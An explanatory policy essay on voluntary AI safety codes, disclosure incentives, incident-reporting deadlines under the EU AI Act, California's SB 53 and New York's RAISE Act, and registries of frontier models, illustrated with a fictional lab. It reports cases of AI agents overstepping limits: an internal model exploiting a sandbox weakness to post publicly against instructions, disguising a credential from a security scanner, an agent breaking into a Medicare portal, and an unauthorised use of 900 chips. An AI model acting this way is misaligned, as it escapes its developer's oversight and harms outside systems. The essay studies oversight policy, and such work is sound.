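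The code provides little transparency. Monitoring would start during training, early enough to be useful, but the findings would go to the company's own board. None of the code's four layers requires a company to tell the public or the government anything, whereas the 2023 commitments included reporting to both. Anthropic's separate plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company goes further than the document it signed.

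### What companies say and what they disclose

Experts endorsed most of these practices before the first pledge existed. In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 specialists from laboratories, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 of them replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. Respondents from the laboratories were more enthusiastic on average than those from universities or civil society.

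Respondents were least enthusiastic about giving outsiders advance notice. Ranked by average agreement, registering large training runs with a government came 43rd, notifying a government before deployment 46th, and notifying other laboratories last. Assessing a model's risks before deployment came first. Even the lowest-ranked practices had more support than opposition, but the researchers had picked the sample by hand, and agreeing did not commit respondents to anything. They were giving their opinions on what laboratories should do, before anyone had asked their employers to sign a code.

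Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories of the 2023 pledges had kept them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on evidence available up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

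A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders could not verify the pledges than that companies broke them. They also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, since a company may already have been doing the same things. As a simple improvement, Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report six months after signing, listing what it has done about each commitment.

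The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure, in which university researchers score what the main developers disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself and its risks, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and the companies could contest the results.

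| | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The four companies that joined the index in 2025 all ranked in the bottom half. In 2024 every company filled in its own report. In 2025 six of the 13 did not, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves, and those six scored about half as much as the others.

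Some of the decline is real, however. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and a few stopped disclosing facts they had published. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

Companies across the industry disclose little about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effects on society. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used, and the developers thought to use the most compute were the most secretive about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. Companies are much more open about terms of use and lists of changes, which help them sell and support a product. Because several laws set their thresholds in compute,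 secrecy about compute weakens the hope that voluntary codes will reveal strong AI research.

The index assesses models that are already on the market, so a company could score 100 without mentioning a model it keeps for internal use. Nine of the 13 companies did, however, publish some sort of roadmap for future models or products.

Signatories of the EU code scored 11 points higher on average than the other companies. The code is unlikely to explain this difference, since it was published halfway through the scoring and its penalties were still a year away. But it may have influenced what companies write about. Google added harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk, to its safety framework.

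Public attention can also push companies to disclose more. When the researchers sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or added enough information to gain almost ten points on average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that British lawmakers questioned Google's delay in publishing a model card (a summary of a model's properties and tests) for Gemini 2.5, in light of the company's public commitments. But this pressure seems to have limits. The five big American developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

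### Why each laboratory waits for the other

Laboratories can promise a lot and disclose little without acting in bad faith. Suppose that Tarn and another fictional laboratory, Kestrel, are each deciding whether to publish a summary of their current training projects. Publishing costs a laboratory $2 million, because its rival can adjust its plans in response. The summary is worth $3 million to the rival, which also learns from the safety results. The table gives each laboratory's gain in millions of dollars, with Tarn's first.

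| | Kestrel publishes | Kestrel stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn publishes | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Tarn stays silent | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Kestrel publishes, Tarn gets 3 by staying silent and 1 by publishing. If Kestrel stays silent, Tarn gets 0 by staying silent too and loses 2 by publishing. Silence is better by 2 in both cases. Kestrel faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had published.

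Conditional commitments remove the risk of going first. Both laboratories could send their summaries to a third party that publishes them only if both arrive. If Kestrel sends a summary, Tarn gets a payoff of 1 by sending its own and 0 otherwise. If Kestrel sends nothing, Tarn gets 0 whatever it does. So Tarn never loses by taking part if the summaries are true. If Kestrel can pass off a false summary, it gets 3 and Tarn loses 2.

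Laboratories have less reason to lie when they publish repeatedly. Suppose two laboratories publish every quarter, and each stops permanently if it catches the other cheating. Let d be the value a laboratory puts on a dollar next quarter compared with a dollar now. Honesty is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). Cheating brings in 3 once and nothing afterwards, so honesty is at least as good if 1/(1 − d) ≥ 3, or d ≥ 2/3. If cheating takes two quarters to detect, the cheat collects 3 + 3d, and d must be at least 0.82. Most companies value next quarter's money more highly than that. A laboratory that expects to win the race to strong AI within months may not, so the arrangement is weakest late in the race, when disclosure matters most.

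Anthropic's revised pause policy is also conditional, but it depends on the company's own lead rather than a rival's promise, so it gives rivals no extra reason to pause.

Customers can change the payoffs directly. If Tarn's customers pay it an extra $2.5 million for publishing, Tarn gets $3.5 million by publishing when Kestrel does, against $3 million for silence. When Kestrel is silent, Tarn gets $0.5 million by publishing, against nothing for silence. Any premium above the $2 million cost of publishing makes it the better choice whatever Kestrel does. The index is fairly consistent with this: companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than double the average for companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask questions about the model, but it has much less reason to ask about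 a training run whose product it may never be able to buy.

**Legal liability for false public statements** affects only laboratories that make statements. A false summary saves Tarn the $2 million that a true one would cost. If investigators have a one-in-four chance of catching the lie, a penalty above $8 million makes lying more expensive on average than telling the truth. But fear of lawsuits can also encourage laboratories to say nothing. Wan and colleagues give this as a reason why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. Liability is therefore most useful where a law, contract or customer already requires the company to make a statement.

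Asking for disclosure is at least easier than asking for restraint. *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, a 2018 preprint by Worley, uses a similar table for the race to build AGI. Two companies each spend $1 trillion to compete for a market worth $4 trillion, and each does $2 trillion better by racing than by cooperating, whatever the other does. To deter racing, an industry body would need inspections, contractual fines and other sanctions that together cost a racing company more than $2 trillion. It seems unlikely that such a body could collect that much from its own members, and Worley accepts that states might have to enforce some of the measures.

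### Do codes prepare the way for law or delay it?

A voluntary code can take effect long before a law. The companies that signed in July 2023 took on their commitments at once, while the EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and its penalties for model developers began only in August 2026. Codes are also easier to correct. The White House asked companies that mostly don't build models to protect their model weights, and the same mistake in a statute would have been harder to fix. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and use one approach in countries with different legal systems.

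Supporters also see codes as drafts of later laws, and some evidence supports this. The 2023 signatories said they would follow their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish them. The 2026 Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

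The opposing worry is that a code makes a law seem unnecessary. Worley counts TrustArc, which certifies the privacy practices of websites, as a successful industry scheme and credits it with keeping governments outside the EU from regulating online privacy much. People who wanted privacy laws would call that a failure. Worley also admits that an industry body for AGI could make it look as if more was happening than really was. The Accord raises the same worry. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it came amid growing calls for regulation, and the president called it "self-policing". Three years after the first White House pledges, the federal government had responded to much more capable models with another voluntary document, which promised less disclosure.

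That sequence doesn't prove that the pledges delayed a law. Congress might have passed nothing anyway, and in that case even a weak code was better than none. The EU avoided much of the problem by passing the law first. Its code only fills in the details, so companies cannot use it to put off a duty they already have. A pledge that comes before any law could gain some of this protection from an expiry date, after which the signatories would have to renew it publicly or explain why they had not.

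## Reporting planned and current projects to government

A legal duty to report also binds companies that would never sign a voluntary code. Its effect depends heavily on when the government receives the report.

### When a report could arrive

The table follows Tarn's project and shows what an authority with suitable powers could still do at each stage.

| Stage | Date | What an authority could still do |
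|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | January | Ask for better security, safeguards or tests before Tarn has spent much money |
| Start of the run | 1 March | Agree on points at which Tarn will test the unfinished model |
| Run passes 10^26 operations | About 20 April | Arrange tests during the remaining two-thirds of the run |
| First internal use | August | Question the model's permissions and how Tarn monitors its work |
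| Incident | October | Contain the damage and warn anyone affected |
| Public release | February | Prepare other agencies, or delay the release if the law allows it |

An early report leaves an authority more options but gives it less information. In January Tarn can state its planned compute, purpose and safeguards, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. By August Tarn has test results, but the model is already writing code. An authority that wants both needs at least two reports, a short one before the run and a fuller one when internal use begins.

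### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered the early stages of AI projects. It required developers to give the federal government information about their training activities, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), these duties initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

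*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the American rules as of September 2024. Companies had to notify the government before a frontier training run and explain how they protected it from theft and interference. They also had to report large data centres, as well as large computing jobs they ran for foreign customers. These last reports gave officials a way to notice undeclared training runs.

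Belfield saw advance notice as a first step. Regulators might next ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear plants submit. Eventually some runs might need approval in advance, as rocket launches do, which would turn reporting into licensing. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after Belfield wrote, without needing a vote in Congress.

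### Two weeks' notice in the EU

The nearest current equivalent is Article 52 of the EU AI Act. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the Act's compute threshold for "systemic risk", 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. According to a guide by METR (2026), the Act's safety rules bind companies that have used or expect to use more compute than this to train a model that is or will be deployed in the EU. The AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

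Tarn's planned run is thirty times the threshold, so if Tarn means to sell the model in Europe, its two weeks to give notice begin in January. Claiming that it couldn't be sure of crossing the threshold until the run was under way would gain Tarn little. At 2 × 10^24 operations a day, the run passes 10^25 on its fifth day, so the notice would be due by about 19 March, still more than four months before internal use.

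The main weakness is that notification is tied to the European market. A company that trains a model in the United States and plans to use it only internally there may not have to give notice. If it later decides to sell the model in Europe, it will give notice only after the period of internal use.

### California's SB 53

California has the most developed American law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers a developer once it has begun a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so Tarn would be covered from 1 March. But the law does not require Tarn to tell the state about the run.

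If Tarn's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. The framework must cover internal use as well as release. For example, Tarn must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it secures unreleased weights, and what it does about models that might evade its oversight. If Tarn materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

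Tarn must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* links to a confidential portal for these summaries. They are the only reports under SB 53 from which officials could routinely learn about a model before its release. Their length and quality depend on assessments that the developer designs. New York will require similar summaries from 2027.

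SB 53 requires a public report on the model itself only when the developer deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Use by Tarn's own engineers doesn't count as deployment, and neither does access for outside testers. Tarn's report would therefore be due in February, six months after the company began using the model.

Incidents have a separate timetable. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, however. It covers:

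- unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

The unauthorised training job at Tarn in October would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the agent openly reported that it had started a larger test. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, which are harms that could have happened but did not. This would bring in more trivial reports, but it would also cover the October job, the sort of event officials would want to hear about before something worse happened.

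### What to report about internal models

SB 53 does not specify what a summary of internal risk should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions. The table lists them in shortened form, with answers that Tarn might give in November. Charnock and colleagues would prioritize the four marked with an asterisk, because these provide a lot of information with little burden on the company.

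| Subject | Question | Tarn's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the internal model related to public ones? | New model, not a variant of a public one |
| | How does it score on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research? | Well above Tarn's best public model |
| | What share of the computing used to run models internally goes to internally deployed ones? | 70%, averaged over October |
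| | How do its capabilities differ from those of public models?* | Much better at long programming tasks |
| Usage | What tasks does it do? | Writes code and designs experiments |
| | How long does it work without human steering? | Usually several hours |
| | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?* | 40%, by reading the code |
| Safeguards | What safeguards are in place?* | Logging, automated monitoring, human approval of large jobs |
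| | How has the company stress-tested them? | In July, staff tried to get the model to fool the monitor |
| | How does the model score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor it? | Summary attached |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? | Changing its own weights, reading customer data |
| | What rules and reporting channels exist for staff? | A use policy and an incident hotline |
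| | Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond?* | Unapproved use of chips; stop the job |
| | How does the company review its practices? | Every quarter and after incidents |
| | Who has access? | About 200 engineers |

A reported model's relationship to public models suggests what safety training it has probably had. The share of compute used to run the model matters because a model can do more with more compute, and a sharp rise in that share suggests that the company is automating its research. The figure on human review shows how easily a mistake or an act of sabotage could pass into the next model.

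The questions are weaker on past incidents. Tarn's answers are all true, but they omit an agent's unapproved use of 900 chips in October. Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that information about recent incidents would help outsiders judge how often they happen, so the topic deserves its own question. The list also deals with existing models, so it would have to accompany advance notice of training runs rather than replace it.

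Charnock and colleagues considered adding a section on internal use to the model card, often called a system card. This would be convenient, but it might leave out work that did not contribute to that model, and the card would still appear only at release. They prefer a separate report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under this schedule, Tarn would report in August, when its engineers started using the model, and again by November.

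"Significant" is hard to define. Charnock and colleagues repeat an earlier suggestion to require a new report when something invalidates the developer's existing safety case. The report's length could depend on how much the risk had grown, so a quarter with little added risk might need only a page. The developer would still judge its own changes, and frequent reports might encourage it to rush. A fixed quarterly deadline is easier to enforce, and the 90-day limit keeps that advantage.

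Officials would also have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can examine the model. As a partial remedy, they point to METR's May 2026 risk report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### OpenAI's paused model

Much can happen before a report at release would be due. For example, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, so outsiders knew about that success before they heard about the model's misbehaviour.

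In one internal OpenAI test, an unreleased model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's rules required entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Several later record-setting entries used it, so the model had contributed to research outside the company before most people knew that it could.

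On another task, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user why it was doing so.

OpenAI built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole course of the model's work rather than single actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor and then restored limited access.

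OpenAI acted responsibly in many ways, but it published its account several weeks after restoring access and did not give the date of the pause. An authority notified at the time of the pause could have asked to see the new safeguards before anyone used the model again, whereas by 20 July it could only ask about a decision OpenAI had already made.

SB 53 probably would not have produced that notice. The model was not yet deployed in the law's sense, so no public report was due. Nobody was injured, and it is hard to call a model deceptive when its output disclosed the workaround. OpenAI might have mentioned the problems in a quarterly summary if it had assessed them as a catastrophic risk. Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, both the pause and the return to use would very likely count as significant changes and lead to reports.

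### The Medicare case

The timing rules matter even more when an internal model affects outsiders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while doing research on medical spending. Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregated data rather than individual patients' records, as Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, reported. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

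- **18 June:** The agent gets into the portal. In Australia it is already the early morning of 19 June.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
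- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.

Australia had no deadline that clearly covered such a case. The next table shows when a report would have been due under each of three existing or proposed periods, depending on when the period began. The two-day period is the shortest in the EU code of practice. From 2027, New York's law will allow 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days, which is also the longest period in the EU code.

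| The period begins when | 2 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets in, 18 June | 20 June | 21 June | 3 July |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident, 12 August | 14 August | 15 August | 27 August |
| OpenAI finishes investigating (taken here as 10 September) | 12 September | 13 September | 25 September |

OpenAI could not have met the dates in the first row, because it did not yet know about the incident. The email of 10 September is 14 to 27 days late by the dates in the second row, but on time by those in the third. The choice of starting point therefore matters more here than the choice between a two-day and a 15-day deadline.

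OpenAI's explanation was close to the reasoning behind the third row. It had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A company can share early findings and a detailed account later if the law requires reports in stages. Under the EU code, a signatory sends a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). SB 53 similarly lets a developer amend its first report.

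An early warning would have been useful even without the details. The vulnerability was still there in mid-September, so someone else could have exploited it during the month when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not. Australia's home affairs minister said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, whereas before AI they took two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is roughly right, 15 days is a very long time to wait before warning the owner of a vulnerable system.

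A deadline could have shortened only part of the delay. Of the 84 days between the break-in and the email, 55 passed before the date of OpenAI's internal record, and no rule that starts at discovery could have reduced that period. There were also delays on the Australian side, where the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

The case also shows why the definition of a reportable incident matters. It probably would not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent was getting around Medicare's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. Even if it had been reportable, the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 allows the state to pass reports to the US federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

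*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July, has a broader definition that would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it caused no injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the bill's reporting period as 72 hours. OpenAI said its models had taken actions that it "did not intend", so the Medicare case would arguably qualify, and the report would have been due by 15 August.

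Australia is now working on its own rule. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for events such as misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The time limit is still unclear. According to the Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they supported mandatory reporting of incidents involving agents.

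### Changing plans, trade secrets and unwelcome findings

Developers can object that a report on a planned project may soon be wrong, because a laboratory might cancel a run, enlarge it or change its purpose a week after reporting it. But frontier runs are expensive, and Belfield points out that a lot of planning and internal checking comes before them. By the time a company has reserved thousands of chips for months, it has an estimate of the compute it will use.

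The estimate can still change in ways that matter. Suppose Tarn plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model. A reporting rule could require a correction whenever the planned total crosses a legal threshold or the start date moves substantially. It should not punish a company for an honest forecast that proves wrong. SB 53 already has a similar exception for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

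The paperwork looks manageable. Belfield expected regulation to focus on five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year, which would mean at most 20 initial reports a year. Companies now release models more often than that, so the real number could be several times higher, but a small office could still read them all.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Kolt and colleagues would send information about upcoming runs only to governments, but they would ask for a lot of detail, including the model's architecture, training objectives and techniques. A leaked report would reveal much of how to build the model. An official deciding in January whether to ask Tarn more questions needs only the planned compute, the dates, the purpose and the safeguards. Asking for less at this stage would make a leak less damaging and would probably meet less resistance.

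SB 53 offers some protection for what companies submit. It exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law, and only staff who need the internal-use summaries may see them. A developer may also black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. Charnock and colleagues add that some facts, such as a model's relationship to a public product, could go to regulators first and become public after a short delay. These protections depend on governments keeping the reports secure, which the Medicare portal gives reason to doubt.

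The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report findings discourages companies from looking for them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident because it reviewed old runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without that review, it would have had nothing to report, and a reporting period that starts at discovery would never have begun. The wording of a law can make this worse. In the text on the New York State Senate's site, the 72 hours can start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, which gives the developer a reason to delay that determination.

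Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, so that companies would have less to fear from scrutiny. Confidentiality protects a company's public reputation, but it does little to ease worries about the regulator. Australia's plan is expected to address those worries more directly by giving companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

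A law can also require companies to look for incidents. Signatories of the EU code have to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. California also accepts incident reports from the public, so a company that avoids looking risks someone else telling the state first. Neither rule would have helped much with the Medicare break-in, because the Australians had not noticed it and only people with access to OpenAI's logs could easily have found it. A duty to search those logs regularly would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to check each month's agent runs for unauthorised access within two weeks of the month's end, a competent search would have found the June break-in by mid-July, about four weeks before the company recorded it.

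## Registering developers and models

In a project report, a developer tells an authority about one project at one moment. Registration creates a standing entry that the developer must keep accurate for as long as the rule applies. Licensing goes further because the developer must wait for approval from an official, who can refuse it. Motoring usually involves both. A driver must pass a test to get a licence, while a car's owner registers it by filling in a form and paying a fee.

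New York's rule requires registration, though its wording resembles licensing. From 2027 the state will forbid large developers to develop a frontier model without a current filing, but the statute gives officials no power to reject an accurate filing because they dislike the project. Some other schemes give officials more discretion than the word "register" suggests.

### What a register adds

When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, officials need to know quickly which developers have models that could have done it and whom to call. A register lists both. It can also help developers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox, where it sat for almost 36 hours. A company registered with an Australian oversight unit would have known whom to call.

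A register also identifies somebody who has to answer for a model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the registration of companies. A company has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so anyone suing it knows where to send them. Without such a rule for AI developers, officials might not know which of a developer's dozen subsidiaries had trained a model.

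Registration also creates an offence that is fairly easy to prove. To show that Tarn had failed to register, a prosecutor would need evidence that its training run was above the threshold, that Tarn met any other conditions, and that it was not on the list. Proving that Tarn had managed a risk badly would be harder, because the prosecutor would have to argue about tests, safeguards and probabilities. Evidence about compute can be hard to get, but the prosecutor does not have to show that the model was dangerous, so an authority can act against an undeclared project before it has done any harm.

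### Karnow's Turing Registry

*Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) proposed tying registration to a program's intelligence through a "Turing Registry", a name taken from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Karnow, an American lawyer, expected software agents to book flights, deal with hotels and help run power grids, often in groups spread across many companies' computers. He argued that when such a group caused damage, no court could sensibly pick out one program or programmer as the legal cause. As a result, he argued, some victims would get nothing, and some developers would pay for harm they could not have foreseen.

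His registry would have resembled an insurer more than a government office. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer submits an agent for examination.
2. The registry assesses the risk. It asks, for example, which decisions the agent can make alone, how widely it can interact with other programs, and how quickly it shuts itself down after entering another network.
3. The registry quotes a premium, which rises with the agent's intelligence, because Karnow expected creative and adaptable agents to be riskier.
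4. Once the developer pays, the registry puts an encrypted certificate in the agent. Airlines, hotels and other businesses let only certified agents into their systems.
5. If a certified agent is involved in an accident, the registry compensates the victim without asking who was at fault.

Developers would join without a law forcing them to, since an agent that nobody lets in is useless. The premium would also give them a reason to build agents with no more power than the job requires. Suppose two agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. One that can cause $1 million of damage to a booking system needs a premium of at least $1,000 to cover the expected loss, while one that can cause $10 billion of damage through a power grid needs at least $10 million.

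This calculation fails for strong AI because the worst losses people fear are larger than any insurer could pay. Karnow suggested that registries might cap their payouts. A cap would keep a registry solvent but leave victims to bear most of the cost of a disaster.

Karnow also warned that agents might rewrite themselves or send parts of themselves elsewhere, so a certificate attached to the original code could soon describe a program that no longer existed. He therefore wanted every message an agent sent to carry the certificate, and the receiving computer to reject any message without one. Today's developers also keep changing their models after release, so later proposals require them to update their registry entries.

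The scheme requires a certificate when an agent enters somebody else's computer, so a model that works only inside its developer's company would never need one, however intelligent it was.

### National registries of large models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a compulsory, state-run register. Gillian Hadfield was a professor at the University of Toronto and an adviser to OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publisher. They complained that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose, and that the public could not tell who was building more powerful models.

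One proposal for mandatory registration would set the threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then the leading public model. Developers of models above it would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the model and the data themselves. The office would protect trade secrets, whereas the draft EU AI Act of the time would have put model details in a public database.

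Hadfield and colleagues would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. A bank buying access to a model would then ask the seller for proof of registration, much as Karnow's airlines would have asked for a certificate. This would spread enforcement among thousands of customers, who have an interest in staying within the law.

The ban also brings the scheme close to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues would punish inadequate or deceptive disclosures with at least removal from the register. A developer that lost its entry would immediately lose every lawful customer. If officials could decide for themselves what counts as "inadequate", they could shut down a product they disliked by repeatedly asking for more information about it. Allowing developers to appeal to a court, and keeping their entries in force until it rules, would remove most of this danger.

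McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, developed the idea in more detail a year later. Their register would have no licensing requirements or mandatory safety standards. It would ask mainly for information that developers already have, and only for what the register needs. Developers could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones. They would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues also kept customers' duty to check that a model is registered.

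Proposals to register AI developers and models draw on registers in other industries, which range from little more than a directory to something nearly as demanding as a licence. US food facilities give not much more than a name, an address, contact details and the types of food they handle. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires detailed safety data from companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year. US organisations that work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins face inspections, and their key staff undergo background checks.

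Timing is the main weakness of the 2024 design. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it to the public, so Tarn could file in February, six months after its engineers began using the model. Both proposals are meant to show governments who is building powerful AI, but the duty to check applies only once there are customers. Under the 2024 design, a laboratory that wanted to reach strong AI before selling anything could lawfully stay off the register.

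### China's filings

China has had compulsory filing for longer than any American state. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must file its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use and its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. The Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, then issues a filing number, which the provider must display. Because the service can already be running when the provider files, this is formally registration rather than prior approval.

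The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require a security assessment for public services of this kind. In practice, regulators test a chatbot before launch, including on politically sensitive questions, and the company waits for clearance, so the procedure works as an approval even though officials still call it a filing.

China's generative AI rules do not apply to models that developers do not offer to the public in China. The rules strictly control released products but give regulators almost no information about internal research, so they are a poor template for finding strong AI projects early.

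### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will create the clearest American example of a register of frontier developers. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed a first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

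Like California's SB 53, the Act sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for a "large" developer at $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue figure is for the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). Only large developers have to register, though smaller ones have some other duties. The table is based on the New York State Senate's text of the Act and a guide in the National Law Review.

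| What the developer provides | Which developers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement for the register | Large | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a material change | State office, which publishes a list of those that have filed |
| Safety framework | Large | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days | Public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter | State office, in confidence |
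| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All | At or before release | Public |
| Summary of the model's risk assessments and any outside testing | Large | At or before release | Public |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All | Within 72 hours | State office |

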